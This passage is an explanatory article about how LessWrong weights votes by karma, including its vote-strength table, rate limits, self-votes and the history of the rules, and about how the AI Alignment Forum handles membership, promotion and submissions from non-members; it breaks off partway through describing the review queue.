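# Karma-weighted voting and restricted membership on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

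## LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and what karma is for

LessWrong is a public blog and discussion forum about human reasoning, founded in 2009. It also carries much of the public writing on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to. The AI Alignment Forum is a smaller site for alignment researchers. It opened in 2018 and runs on LessWrong's software and database.

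Readers of both sites vote on posts and comments. The votes give each item a score and each author a running total, called karma, and these numbers affect what readers see first and how much a user may do. On LessWrong, a vote from someone with a lot of karma counts for more than a newcomer's. On the Alignment Forum, only a limited group of members may post without review, and a separate karma score counts the votes of people with standing there.

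### From group blog to Lightcone Infrastructure

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), began blogging in 2006 with Robin Hanson and others on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors such as overconfidence and wishful thinking. In 2009, according to Bloom's *A brief history of LessWrong* (2019), he moved to a new community blog, LessWrong, and stocked it with daily essays, which drew a large readership. The first version of the site ran on code from Reddit, the link-sharing site. According to Maxwell, in *User:John Maxwell IV/FAQ*, users voted items up or down, as on Reddit, and the result counted toward the author's karma.

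The original LessWrong site at one stage required 20 karma points before a user could post. One commenter under *Posting now enabled* reported voting quite loosely before that rule and much more carefully after it, leaving alone comments they would previously have upvoted. This is a single report, but the effect is plausible wherever karma determines what users can do.

Activity then fell away. LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* puts the peak in 2011–13, at over 15,000 page views a day, and the trough in 2016–17. It traces the fall mostly to people leaving: around 2013 Yudkowsky turned to AI research, other prominent writers moved to blogs of their own, and much of the community's life shifted to in-person circles in the San Francisco Bay Area. Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation that now runs the site, put more weight on neglect in a funding application written by its head, Oliver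 Habryka. He wrote that maintenance lapsed from about 2012, and that by 2016 poor software and the lack of dedicated moderators had left the site with roughly a quarter of its peak activity. (He dates that peak to 2015, which is hard to square with the site's own history.)

Habryka decided in 2017 to rebuild the forum from scratch and launched the new version late that year. Plans at the time included karma based on chains of trust between users, modelled on Google's PageRank, but the current system weights each vote by the voter's karma total. Activity recovered after the relaunch, but the recovery can't be credited to the voting rules, because the new team changed the software and the moderation at the same time and, as Bloom notes, LessWrong had full-time developers for the first time.

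According to the EA Forum, a sister site for the effective altruism movement, the LessWrong team became Lightcone Infrastructure in 2021. On Lightcone Commons, its platform for coordinating donations, the organisation says it runs LessWrong and Lighthaven, a conference campus in Berkeley. It also runs the Alignment Forum. It is a small charity that depends heavily on private donors. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* set a goal of $2 million for a year's operations, and by June 2026 its donation page showed $1,457,155 raised. Habryka had warned donors that he expected to close the organisation if it raised less than about $1.4 million.

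LessWrong's traffic is well above its old peak. Lightcone counted 22 million page views in 2025, or about 60,000 a day. Submissions have more than tripled, and much of the new material breaks the site's policy on AI-generated text, so the moderators have far more to review than when the current rules took shape.

### Why alignment researchers wanted their own venue

Before 2018 the most technical discussion of alignment took place on a separate site, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, which MIRI had built. Its name came from agent foundations, a mathematical approach to alignment that MIRI favoured. The site was awkward to maintain and made it hard to bring in new researchers. The field had also broadened, and people working on machine-learning approaches needed somewhere to talk to agent-foundations researchers.

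The teams behind the two sites spent several months discussing a replacement built on LessWrong's new code, and they opened a beta in July 2018. A few administrators invited the members. Everything members published also appeared on LessWrong, where anyone could comment, but only members could comment on the Alignment Forum itself. The teams reasoned that public discussion let newcomers learn and get involved, but that a semi-private forum would serve some of researchers' needs better.

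*Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (Habryka, 2018) described the same trade-off when the site launched on 29 October 2018. Specialists want conversations in which everyone knows the background, but a field also has to spread its ideas, train new people and give unknown researchers a chance to prove themselves. A closed mailing list would serve only the specialists. An open forum could meet the field's other needs, but specialists may stop coming if every thread has to start from the basics.

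The compromise was two separate sites with shared user accounts. Everything published on the Alignment Forum also appears automatically on LessWrong (crossposting), and members can promote good LessWrong posts and comments to the Alignment Forum. Someone whose work members often promote, and who receives enough of their votes, becomes a candidate for membership. The old forum closed, and the team imported its posts.

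Membership at launch was between 50 and 100 people, from organisations such as MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and the founders expected it to grow slowly. They asked the researchers they had invited to the beta whether the link with LessWrong would make them contribute more or less. Of the 34 who answered, only one expected to contribute less. This is mildly reassuring about the design, but people who had accepted an invitation to the beta were unlikely to be its strongest critics.

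### Scores and karma

The *score* of a post or comment is the sum of the weighted votes on it. Upvotes raise the score and downvotes lower it. A user's *karma* is the running total of points from other people's votes on everything the user has written. LessWrong's pages often use the word "karma" for both, which causes some confusion because a post with a high score may come from an author with little karma, and vice versa.

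A score is the sum of votes that can carry different weights. According to LessWrong's *Vote Strength*, a normal one-click vote is worth 1 point, or 2 points once the voter has 1,000 karma. Suppose a comment gets normal upvotes from four people with less than 1,000 karma and three people with more, and a normal downvote from one person with less. Its score from these eight votes is 4 × 1 + 3 × 2 − 1 = 9. A strong vote, cast by holding the button down, is worth 1 to 16 points depending on the voter's karma, so a few high-karma users can shift a score more than a crowd of new ones. Hovering over a score shows the number of votes.

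LessWrong's FAQ says an upvote should mean "I want to see more of this" and a downvote should mean the opposite. This is a looser standard than truth or quality. A reader can upvote a careful argument whose conclusion is wrong, or downvote a correct remark that everyone has heard before. To let readers register agreement separately, the site added an agree/disagree vote on comments in 2022, which does not affect karma. LessWrong also asks users to judge the item rather than its author. It bans mass voting in either direction and voting from duplicate accounts, and moderators can revoke a user's right to vote and reverse their past votes.

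### What a score does to visibility

The score matters most on the front page. LessWrong ranks its latest posts with the same formula as Hacker News, a technology link site. The formula divides a post's points by a power of its age, so every post sinks over time, but a high score slows its fall. In 2025 the team added a front-page feed that also draws on older material and is meant to suit each reader's tastes, which makes it harder to trace how the score affects what readers see.

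Scores also influence the order of comments under a post, and the site collapses comments that score badly, so a reader has to click to see them. One user described under the FAQ how this ordering favors early comments. Most readers look only at the comments near the top, so a good early comment gets more views and therefore more upvotes, while an equally good comment posted two days later sits at the bottom, where few people find it.

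The same user proposed ranking comments by upvotes per view, using the estimate

(*u* + *a*) / (*v* + *b*)

where *u* is the number of upvotes, *v* is the number of page views since the comment appeared, and *a*/*b* is the usual ratio of upvotes to views. The two constants keep a comment with one upvote and three views from leaping to the top. Take *a* = 1 and *b* = 50. An early comment with 10 upvotes from 1,000 views gets 11/1,050, or about 0.010. A late one with 3 upvotes from 100 views gets 4/150, or about 0.027, and would rank higher despite having fewer than a third of the upvotes. One reply, apparently from the team, suggests that its developers thought they had already moved the default away from a plain ordering by score, so the problem may be smaller now than the complaint implies.

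Both votes and moderators' decisions affect how many people see a post. Moderators classify a post as Frontpage if it has lasting relevance to the site's main interests and is written to explain rather than persuade. Other posts are Personal blogposts, which the default list of latest posts leaves out. Moderators also pick about three posts a week as Curated and send them to a mailing list that had over 30,000 subscribers in January 2025, so a post with a middling score can reach a very large audience.

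### What a user's karma unlocks

Moderators review a new user's first post or comment before karma plays any role, and may reject it. After that, most of the thresholds apply automatically. The table combines LessWrong's published voting and moderation thresholds with the posting limits in *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong*, all as of 25 January 2025.

| Total karma | Effect on LessWrong |
|---|---|
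| −1 or lower | One comment a day and one post every two weeks |
| Below 5 | Three comments a day and two posts a week |
| Above 50 | May moderate comments on their own Personal blogposts |
| 1,000 | A normal vote counts for 2 points instead of 1 |
| Above 2,000 | May moderate comments on their own Frontpage posts |

Authors with high karma can moderate their own posts by deleting comments and banning particular people from commenting, which gives them some control over who can publicly respond to them. A newcomer needs only a handful of upvotes to pass 5 karma. The team chose that limit to slow down people who post a lot of weak material before learning the site's norms.

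A second set of limits depends on recent karma, the net result of other people's votes on a user's last 20 posts and comments. If that figure is 1 or less, the user drops back to three comments a day, unless their total karma is at least 2,000. If it falls to −5 and at least four different people have cast downvotes, the limit becomes one comment a day. The minimum number of downvoters exists so that one angry reader can't silence somebody. The published rules are not entirely consistent about who is subject to the limits. A later note confines the escalating limits to users with negative total karma, but several entries in the list don't include that condition.

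None of these thresholds grants access to the Alignment Forum. A person with thousands of points on LessWrong can still need an administrator or a member to approve their work before it appears there.

### Whose votes count, and who gets in

LessWrong weights votes by karma, its measure of the respect a user has earned from the community, so that respected users have more influence than new sign-ups. The Alignment Forum also restricts membership and keeps a separate tally of votes from people in the field.

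At an academic journal, an editor chooses the referees and decides what to print. The Alignment Forum's founders had that model in mind. They wrote that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a journal or a conference, but that an online forum could make peer review faster and more comprehensive. Unlike referees, who have to give reasons and usually do so before publication, voters give no reasons and vote on work that is already public.

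This matters more because, for much of the field's history, its work first appeared on the forums. In a funding application, Lightcone claims that the vast majority of public thinking on existential risk from AI, especially before 2022, took place on the two sites. A claim made to seek funding calls for some caution, but the examples are real. *Embedded Agency*, by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI, came out as a series of posts on the Alignment Forum in the weeks after its launch. Evan Hubinger, who went on to lead an alignment team at the AI company Anthropic, said a forum FAQ about Paul Christiano's research agenda helped bring him to work on it.

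Open Philanthropy, a foundation that used to fund Lightcone, collected somewhat more systematic evidence by surveying about 200 people working on global catastrophic risks in 2020 and about 350 in 2023. The answers suggested that the two sites had influenced many careers in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had invited people whose work it already thought promising, so the surveys provide little evidence about people the sites discouraged.

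A newcomer who reads a claim about alignment in a forum post often has no referee's report to consult. If they know enough to follow the argument and the replies, they can read those. Otherwise, they have to rely on the post's karma score and perhaps on whether it appears on the Alignment Forum.

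## How vote strength grows with karma

A LessWrong user's vote gets stronger in steps as their karma rises, and each step takes more karma than most earlier steps. A new user's normal and strong votes are each worth 1 point. A strong vote is worth 3 points at 100 karma, 6 at 1,000, and the maximum of 16 at 500,000.

The table gives the scale from LessWrong's published list, which the team last edited in April 2024. LessWrong still listed the same values in November 2025. The last two columns are calculated from the thresholds.

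| Karma | Normal vote | Strong vote | Extra karma for this step | Multiple of previous threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 10 | – |
| 100 | 1 | 3 | 90 | 10 |
| 250 | 1 | 4 | 150 | 2.5 |
| 500 | 1 | 5 | 250 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 | 500 | 2 |
| 2,500 | 2 | 7 | 1,500 | 2.5 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 8 | 2,500 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 | 5,000 | 2 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 | 15,000 | 2.5 |
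| 50,000 | 2 | 11 | 25,000 | 2 |
| 75,000 | 2 | 12 | 25,000 | 1.5 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 | 25,000 | 1.33 |
| 175,000 | 2 | 14 | 75,000 | 1.75 |
| 250,000 | 2 | 15 | 75,000 | 1.43 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 | 250,000 | 2 |

Vote strength stays the same between karma thresholds, so a user with 24,999 karma still has a strong vote of 9. A strong vote reaches half its maximum strength at 5,000 karma, which is 1% of the karma needed for the maximum.

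### How close the scale is to a logarithm

On a logarithmic scale, a vote would gain one point each time the voter's karma multiplied by some fixed number. LessWrong's scale behaves roughly like this from 100 to 50,000 karma, where every threshold is either 2 or 2.5 times the one before it. A simple formula fits that stretch well:

strong vote ≈ 3 × log₁₀(karma) − 3

The term log₁₀(karma) is the power to which 10 must be raised to give the karma total, so it is 2 at 100 karma, 3 at 1,000 and 4 at 10,000. The formula then gives 3, 6 and 9 points, as in the table, so each tenfold increase in karma adds three points. Between 100 and 1,000 karma, the formula would put the thresholds at 215 and 464, but the site uses 250 and 500.

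The site gives stronger votes than the logarithmic formula at both ends of the scale. A strong vote reaches 2 points at 10 karma, while the formula would require about 46. Users with the most karma get a point or two more than the formula would give them. At 100,000 karma a strong vote is worth 13 points instead of 12, and it reaches 16 points at 500,000 karma instead of over 2 million.

When the designers introduced strong votes in 2018, they explained that they "just picked some numbers that felt right", because a base-5 logarithm had steps that were too coarse and smaller bases produced odd-looking thresholds. A note in the same discussion compared the result to a base-2 logarithm, and a developer later described it as roughly base 3 with heavy rounding. The published thresholds fit a base slightly above 2. The thresholds for 10, 11, 12 and 13 points are evenly spaced, at 25,000, 50,000,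 75,000 and 100,000 karma. The developer who wrote the scale acknowledged that the steps between 11 and 13 points are far from logarithmic, but no longer remembered why.

The team chose the general shape of the scale deliberately, though. They wanted good writers to reach a middling vote strength fairly easily and still have room to grow. A developer argued that capping strong votes at 5 points would have left little difference between a user with 2,000 karma and one with 200,000. On the actual scale, their strong votes are worth 6 and 14 points.

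It also means that influence grows much more slowly than karma. A user with 25,000 karma has fifty times as much as a user with 500, but a strong vote only twice as heavy, so two of the less established users can cancel it out. (The reasons for giving experienced users any extra weight belong to the argument about filtering noise.)

### From the 2018 test to the current rule

The team first put strong votes on a test copy of the site and asked users to try them. In the announcement, normal votes were worth 1 to 3 points and strong votes 1 to 15, although one tester asked why the scale went up to 16. After the feedback, the team moved the system to the live site, where most long-standing users then had a normal vote of 2 and a strong vote between 4 and 12.

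The *EA Forum 2.0 Initial Announcement* records the original scale, because the EA Forum adopted the same system. Strong votes on that scale already reached 16 points at 500,000 karma. Normal votes had one more step than they do now, rising to 3 points at 25,000 karma. No EA Forum user had enough karma for a 3-point normal vote at the time.

LessWrong removed that step in February 2020, and since then no normal vote has been worth more than 2 points. The developers had disagreed from the start about whether a normal vote should grow with karma. One thought it should always be worth 1 point, with only strong votes varying by karma. Habryka thought it important that people who knew the site's culture should also have a heavier normal vote. The current rule falls between these positions, since a normal vote's weight increases only once, at 1,000 karma.

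Descriptions of the old rule stayed in circulation for a long time. LessWrong's FAQ sent readers to an outdated copy of the code in which normal votes still went up to 3, and a user asked for a correction. In the discussion under the EA Forum post *Eliminate or Adjust Strong Upvotes to Improve the Forum*, one participant relied on a four-year-old description of the scale until another pointed out that the 3-point normal vote no longer existed.

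### Choosing between a normal and a strong vote

A voter can choose between only two vote strengths at any time. Someone with 1,000 karma can move a score by 2 points or by 6, and one tester complained that he could not give 1 or 4 when that seemed right. The gap widens as karma grows. The choice is between 2 and 10 points at 25,000 karma, and would be between 2 and 16 at 500,000.

Below 10 karma, strong and normal votes count the same. The ratio between them rises to five just below 1,000 karma (5 against 1), then falls to three at 1,000 because the normal vote doubles (6 against 2). It doesn't return to five until 25,000 karma.

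The team considered letting users choose any vote strength up to their maximum, but decided against it in 2018, partly because users would have to make too fine a decision every time they voted. A developer later considered having each extra click add a point, but found that this made the interface too complicated.

The team also set no quota on strong votes. They hoped that good faith and the small nuisance of holding down the button would keep people from using them on everything. A tester objected that users who respect an unwritten norm of restraint end up with less influence than users who ignore it. The objection is fair, and the team seems to have taken it seriously. *LW Update 2018-07-01* (2018) announced that the developers intended to add limits later, most likely by making a user's strong votes weaker the more often they used them. The published scale includes no such reduction.

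There is a little evidence about how people choose between normal and strong votes. One user reviewed six weeks of their own voting and posted the results beneath LessWrong's list of vote strengths. They had cast strong votes on at most 1–2% of comments and strongly upvoted between 5% and 25% of posts. They added that they often use strong votes during community controversies, none of which occurred in that period. Several other users with heavy votes have reported using strong votes less as their vote strength increased, because 10 points looks enormous on a comment that would otherwise have 5. All of these users volunteered their accounts, and people who strongly upvote everything have less reason to come forward.

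### Should downvotes cost the author more?

Vote strength depends on karma, so the rules for earning karma matter as much as the table. In 2018 the developers worried that people were two or three times as reluctant to downvote as to upvote, which would let an active user gain karma, and so voting power, by writing many unremarkable comments. They tentatively suggested subtracting each downvote two or three times from the author's karma while leaving the displayed score unchanged.

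Commenters on *LW Update 2018-07-01* raised two main problems: the site already seemed cold to some newcomers, and heavier penalties could drive them away. One commenter had nearly decided not to open an account for that reason.

The other problem concerned people who downvote a comment because they think its score is too high. Suppose two new users each write a comment that deserves about 10 points. One comment stands at 10 and the other at 18, so a reader with an 8-point strong vote downvotes the second to bring it level. Both comments now have 10 points, including 1 from the author's own vote. If downvotes had counted triple against karma, the first author would have gained 9 points of karma and the second would have lost 7 (17 − 3 × 8), even though their comments were equally good and had the same score.

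The developers accepted that a system closer to this commenter's suggestion might work better, such as one that gave more weight to downvotes on items that already had low scores. The FAQ's account of karma includes no such multiplier, so the original worry about prolific but mediocre commenters remains unaddressed.

### What a score hides

Suppose three newcomers cast normal downvotes on a comment and one user with 25,000 karma casts a strong upvote. The comment's score is −3 + 10 = +7 before the author's own vote, even though three of the four voters downvoted it.

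A score alone therefore gives only a loose idea of how many people voted. In the 2018 test, one user estimated that a post with 100 points had probably received votes from 20 to 50 people, and that strong votes of up to 15 points would widen the range to 10 to 50. The theoretical range is much wider, since seven people with the maximum strong vote could produce a score above 100, and so could 101 newcomers with normal votes.

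The vote count helps with some of this, because it distinguishes a comment that nobody voted on from one that divided 80 voters, even if both have a score of 0. One commenter argued that divisive comments are often among the most valuable. The count also reveals some strong votes. A normal vote is worth at most 2 points, so if a comment's score is more than twice its number of votes, at least one person must have strongly upvoted it.

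The vote count includes both upvotes and downvotes, so a comment that most voters disliked can show the same score and vote count as one that every voter liked. If three newcomers downvote a comment, one user gives it a 10-point upvote, and its author's vote adds 1 point, the site would show 10 − 3 + 1 = 8 points from five votes. A comment with normal upvotes from three users above 1,000 karma and one newcomer, plus the author's 1 point, would also show 3 × 2 + 1 + 1 = 8 points from five votes.

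The team could have prevented this by showing a full breakdown of votes, and in 2018 one of the developers tried it. In the discussion of *LW Update 2018-07-01*, the developer reported feeling bad on seeing any downvotes, but feeling fine when working out a rough breakdown from the score and the total. That reaction is the stated reason for the current display. A user of the original LessWrong, which showed the percentage of positive votes, similarly remembered becoming defensive when a popular comment turned out to have some downvotes. Another user strongly preferred to see the downvotes and had sometimes set out to write posts that would attract both kinds of vote. The developer admitted not knowing how common their own reaction was, so the decision rests on very little evidence, and it leaves readers without the information they would need in the example above.

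Few people have very heavy votes, so a sudden jump of 12 or 13 points in a quiet thread narrows down who might have cast the vote. One tester with a heavy vote found this more awkward than open voting, because the other person in the conversation could guess who had voted but couldn't be sure. The team considered attaching names to strong upvotes and even making all votes public, but neither idea had a clear advantage. A developer said that after two weeks with the new system, they generally still couldn't tell who was voting on what.

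In a later discussion, one of the site's developers underestimated the largest strong votes, saying from memory that they went up to about 10 points and that perhaps two or three users had that many. Others checked the code and put Yudkowsky's strong vote at 13 points, which requires at least 100,000 karma.

If a reader with 25,000 karma strongly upvotes one comment in an argument and strongly downvotes the reply, the gap between the two scores changes by 20 points. Ten newcomers would each have to vote the opposite way on both comments to undo this.

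### Voting for a direction or for a total

Scores are harder still to interpret because people vote in different ways. Some upvote whatever they like, regardless of the current score. Others vote to move the score towards the total they think the comment deserves. A developer who interviewed users made a rough guess that 30% to 60% think about scores in the second way.

When some readers vote to move a comment toward the score they think it deserves, the final score depends on the order in which people vote. Suppose a comment starts at 1 point and three readers will each give it a 2-point upvote whatever its score. A fourth reader, also with a 2-point vote, thinks it deserves 5. If the fourth reader votes first, they see a score of 1 and upvote the comment, which ends at 1 + 2 + 6 = 9. If they vote last, they see a score of 7 and downvote it to 5.

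One critic of voting towards a target score argued under *LW Update 2018-07-01* that it makes the score a worse estimate of what the community thinks, because a voter with a target cancels out other people's votes above that level. The reply was that if voters ignore the current score, it largely measures how many people read the comment, which is also why early comments have an advantage. Voting towards a target counters this by holding down popular comments, which leaves room for obscure ones. The critic was largely persuaded.

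A developer expected the errors to shrink over time, since people can return to a comment and change their vote when its score has gone too far. But people may never revisit a comment in an old thread. A middling score could mean that readers thought the comment was middling, that few people saw it, or that many liked it and stopped voting once the score looked about right.

### The author's own vote

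Every new post and comment starts with an upvote from its author. A comment gets a normal vote, so it starts at 1 point, or at 2 if the author has at least 1,000 karma. A post gets a strong vote, so it can start anywhere from 1 to 16 points. A newcomer's post starts at 1, and a post by someone with 25,000 karma starts at 10.

When strong votes first reached the live site, comments started with a strong vote from their own author. Users soon objected. One pointed out that most other people's votes were normal and that most comments receive few votes. The score of a typical comment therefore reflected who had written it far more than what others thought of it.

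The arithmetic supports this complaint. Suppose two equally good comments each get normal upvotes from three newcomers. Under the original rule, the comment by an author with 25,000 karma would have shown 10 + 3 = 13 points, and the one by a new user would have shown 1 + 3 = 4. The first would have appeared more than three times as popular, even though readers had given both the same support.

Another user wanted a smaller self-vote for more personal reasons. They sometimes wanted to make a minor remark without giving it a high score, but if they lowered their own vote by hand, people might think somebody else had downvoted it. They also suspected that a high starting score discouraged other people from upvoting, which would leave established authors with less encouragement from votes. This effect seems quite likely among readers who vote to move a comment towards the score they think it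 should have.

The developers changed the default for comments on 1 July 2018 and left posts as they were. In the example above, the established author's comment would now show 2 + 3 = 5 points and the newcomer's would show 4. This mostly answers the complaint for comments, but a little-read post by a well-known author can still get most of its score from that author. On the front page, the difference probably matters most in the first hours, before many other people have voted.

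Authors may still strongly upvote their own comments manually. The developers intended to allow this for comments the author considers important, and expected the planned limits on strong votes to keep it under control. Without those limits, only manners discourage it, and at least one EA Forum user called the practice crass. The same user defended automatic self-votes, arguing that authors normally endorse what they write, that a higher starting score gives new readers a small hint about whom the forum trusts, and that nobody enjoys seeing a 0 beside a new comment.

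A self-vote changes the score of a post or comment but adds nothing to the author's karma, so nobody can strengthen their vote by upvoting themselves. The scores on a person's posts and comments therefore add up to more than their karma. If someone has written 1,000 comments with a 2-point self-vote on each, their comment scores include 2,000 points that don't count toward their karma.

### What happens to votes already cast

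A vote appears to keep the strength it had when it was cast, even if the voter's karma later grows. The best evidence comes from a user who wrote a program to calculate self-votes with the vote-strength functions from LessWrong's code. They noted that authors who have gained karma can remove an old self-vote and cast it again at its new strength, which would be pointless if the site updated old votes automatically. For example, an author who had 900 karma when they published a post gave it a self-vote worth 5 points. If they now have 25,000 karma and vote again, the new vote is worth 10, so the post's score rises by 5 but their karma stays the same.

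When strong votes were introduced in 2018, the team planned to convert everyone's existing upvotes into normal votes on the new scale, worth 1, 2 or 3 points depending on the voter's karma at the time of the conversion. They thought old posts would otherwise look strangely unpopular beside new ones. Users could then turn any of those votes into strong votes.

One tester wanted the team to freeze the scores of everything imported from the original LessWrong instead, because votes from people reading the archive could gradually outweigh those of the original readers. A single strong upvote today from a reader with 25,000 karma would raise a 2010 post from 12 points to 22.

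## Who may post, vote and promote on the Alignment Forum

Karma mostly affects how much a LessWrong user's vote counts, but the Alignment Forum gives some people rights that others lack. A person can have some of these rights without having all of them.

### Four kinds of standing

The Alignment Forum has two groups between readers and members: authors of promoted work and voters. A *reader* can see everything on the forum and, with a LessWrong account, can comment on the LessWrong copy of any post. An *author of promoted work* has written a LessWrong post or comment that now also appears on the Alignment Forum, and may reply there to comments on it. A *voter* is someone whose votes count toward Alignment Forum karma. A *member* may post and comment anywhere on the forum without review and may promote other people's work to it.

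The table is based mainly on the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021). The entries on voting are based on statements the team made in 2018 and 2019.

| Right on the Alignment Forum | Reader | Author of promoted work | Voter | Member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read posts and comments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Submit work for review | Yes, with an account | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Reply directly to comments on own promoted work | No such work yet | Yes | Yes, if they have any | Yes |
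| Cast votes that count toward Alignment Forum karma | No | Yes under a 2018 rule, now uncertain | Yes | Yes |
| Post and comment anywhere without review | No | No | No | Yes |
| Promote other people's work | No | No | No | Yes |

Suppose a graduate student who isn't a member of the Alignment Forum comments on LessWrong under an Alignment Forum post, and a member promotes the comment. If a researcher on the Alignment Forum asks a question about it, the student can answer there directly. To comment on a different post, she has to write on LessWrong like any other non-member, and a member or an administrator then decides whether the comment also appears on the Alignment Forum.

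Co-authors have not always been able to reply to comments on their posts. In the discussion under *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* (2021), a moderator confirmed that the site let only a post's primary author reply, called this a bug and promised to fix it within days.

Administrators from the LessWrong team have the broadest powers. They invite members and decide on non-members' submissions. According to the AI Alignment Forum, an independent board with representatives from the main alignment organisations oversees major decisions, though the FAQ doesn't mention any role for the board in choosing individual members.

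### How promotion works

A single member or administrator can promote a work to the Alignment Forum. The author doesn't have to request this and keeps full ownership.

Members who are unsure whether a post belongs on the forum can press a button to suggest it. One member wrote in the 2021 discussion that they sometimes did this when a post seemed to belong but they weren't confident enough to decide alone.

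Someone who has published a post on LessWrong can also message the team and ask for a decision on promoting it to the Alignment Forum. A moderator said in 2021 that they answered only one or two such requests a month and could easily handle ten times as many. The moderator also said that relevant, high-quality LessWrong comments usually reached the Alignment Forum within a day. Few people seem to have known this. Another participant had used the forum for a while without realising that comments were regularly promoted from LessWrong.

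The forum has no formal criteria for promotion. The FAQ's rule of thumb is that a thought belongs on the forum if its author would raise it at a research workshop or with a colleague in the lab. The FAQ also gives results from a survey of beta users, who rated how often they would want to see different kinds of content if the forum had one post a day. A rating of 2 meant once every three or four months, 4 meant once every week or two, and 5 meant a third of all posts.

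New theoretical research averaged 4.4, new machine-learning research 4.2, and informal discussion of research methods and assumptions 4.1. Clearer explanations or summaries of earlier research averaged 3.7, and general forecasting about advanced AI 2.2. So newcomers who start by explaining other people's work, as many do, offer something these users wanted, but less often than new results. The survey dates from 2018, but the team was still using it as a guide to members' interests three years later.

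### Voting rights without posting rights

From the start, some people who weren't members could vote on the Alignment Forum. Under the rules of the 2018 beta, an administrator could mark a LessWrong comment as an Alignment Forum comment if its author was contributing particularly well to a discussion there. The author could then vote on Alignment Forum posts and comments and begin to earn Alignment Forum karma, but didn't necessarily gain the right to post.

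The team wanted Alignment Forum karma to reflect what technical researchers thought. This rule let more people vote without letting them publish unreviewed work. It also set a much lower bar than membership, since a single good comment could be enough to qualify.

It's unclear whether the rule still holds. The team warned at the time that the beta's features might change. A moderator wrote in 2019 that members' votes confer Alignment Forum karma, but didn't say whether anyone else's do. The AI Alignment Forum's 2021 FAQ covers posting, promotion and replies in some detail but doesn't mention voting without posting rights. None of these statements withdraws the rule, so the software may well still apply it, but a non-member with one promoted comment can't be sure that their votes count.

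### Why a member is more like a curator than an author

A moderator said in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* that most people with posts on the forum were not members. The moderator compared membership to being a curator, sitting on a conference committee or editing a journal.

The published figures support this. By August 2021, according to the AI Alignment Forum, several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, while the forum had between 50 and 100 members. If "several hundred" means at least 300, then at least 200 contributors, or two-thirds, were not members, even if there were 100 members and all of them had contributed. (The total may include people whose work the team imported from the older forum.)

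The team says the bar for membership is high mainly because members can promote other people's work. A member can bring any number of posts and comments by anyone on LessWrong onto the forum, whereas someone who could only post would add only their own work. Researchers who rely on the forum to filter their reading would notice if a member had poor judgement about what to promote.

Most members seem to use this power very little. The member who mentioned the suggestion button had occasionally promoted comments but never another person's post, and was surprised to hear membership described as curation. The moderator replied that a few users did almost all the promoting, but this was an impression, given without numbers. If it is right, whether a non-member's LessWrong post reaches the Alignment Forum depends heavily on whether one of a handful of people happens to see it.

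It also weakens the case for tying the right to post to the right to promote. The team sets a high bar for membership because members can promote, but most apparently want to join for other reasons, such as to post and comment freely. The forum could in principle let more people post while reserving promotion for a smaller group, just as the 2018 rule separated voting from posting. The drawback is that more unreviewed work would appear, and the moderator reported that nearly all the researchers the team consulted before launch said they wouldn't take part in an open forum.

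### How the forum chooses its members

The team chooses members by invitation. The forum has had an application form since it launched in 2018, but a moderator explained in 2021 that the team doesn't reply to applications. It keeps them as background information and looks at them when it next decides to invite a group of people. The moderator thought "information submission" would be a better name for the form.

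In the AI Alignment Forum's launch FAQ, the team said it would give the power to invite people to one moderator from each of four organisations: the Center for Human-Compatible AI, DeepMind, OpenAI and MIRI. These moderators would know the researchers in their own organisations better than the site's designers did. The team promised to add the moderators' names to the FAQ once it had confirmed them, but the FAQ lists none, so it isn't clear that the plan went ahead.

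A moderator gave a more candid account of the process in 2019, after a newly approved member asked why they had got in. The moderator had gone through a batch of old applications before a writing day at a MIRI summer programme and approved three or four people. They named three usual ways in:

- writing good comments on LessWrong that then get promoted to the Alignment Forum
- doing alignment work that the moderator already knows and thinks is good
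- attending an event whose participants the team thinks should become members.

Commenting on LessWrong is the only route to Alignment Forum membership that is fully open to someone without connections. Moderators are more likely to recognise the work of people already in the field, and events usually have their own selection processes.

The moderator expected to assess people coming through LessWrong by reading their comments on Alignment Forum posts and asking whether work like that would reliably merit promotion. This test is sensible because it relies on what the person has written, but it is hard to prepare for. The moderator admitted it was hard to put into words what made a comment helpful or insightful, and another user had complained that the application page gave people little idea of what to aim for.

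The 2021 FAQ mainly recommends this same route. It advises people who want to join to publish a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong and take part in discussions there. Administrators watch both sites, and someone whose contributions are regularly promoted may eventually be invited.

According to the AI Alignment Forum, working on alignment professionally isn't enough to qualify for membership, even for people doing excellent work, and the team will probably offer membership only after several existing members are excited to see a person's work. One moderator said in the 2021 discussion that the team basically never invited anyone without a long record of good contributions. They told one applicant, a PhD student who had co-written a well-regarded review of research on the forum, that he would need more highly relevant papers or very strong references.

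Selection has depended on someone on the team having time for it. The moderator who described the pathways in 2019 said that for a while nobody had been paying active attention to adding members or promoting work. According to the PhD student, a moderator told his co-author in 2021 that no one was responsible for promoting people to membership. An applicant who heard nothing in either period couldn't tell whether the team had judged their work too weak or hadn't looked at it.

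### How many members there are

The team repeated its 2018 launch figure of 50 to 100 members in August 2021, and this appears to be the latest published estimate.

The range is too wide to show whether membership changed between those dates. It could have doubled, from 50 to 100, and both statements would still be true. The moderator approved three or four new members in 2019, but there is no information about how many left or stopped taking part.

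In 2018 the AI Alignment Forum also estimated that 50 to 100 people worked in the field. The original membership was therefore about as large as the founders' estimate of the field, and presumably few researchers were outside it. The field has grown a great deal since then, so if the forum still has fewer than 100 members, most alignment researchers must now be outside it.

### How a non-member submits work

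Until August 2021, non-members had no way to submit anything on the Alignment Forum itself. They could publish on LessWrong and hope for promotion, or write with a member who could post the result. After a public complaint about the membership process, the team opened a review queue. It works as follows:

1. A non-member writes a post or comment on the Alignment Forum. A notice tells them that they aren't a full member and explains what will happen.
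2. The site immediately publishes the submission on LessWrong. Anyone can read and discuss it there, and the author can go on editing it.
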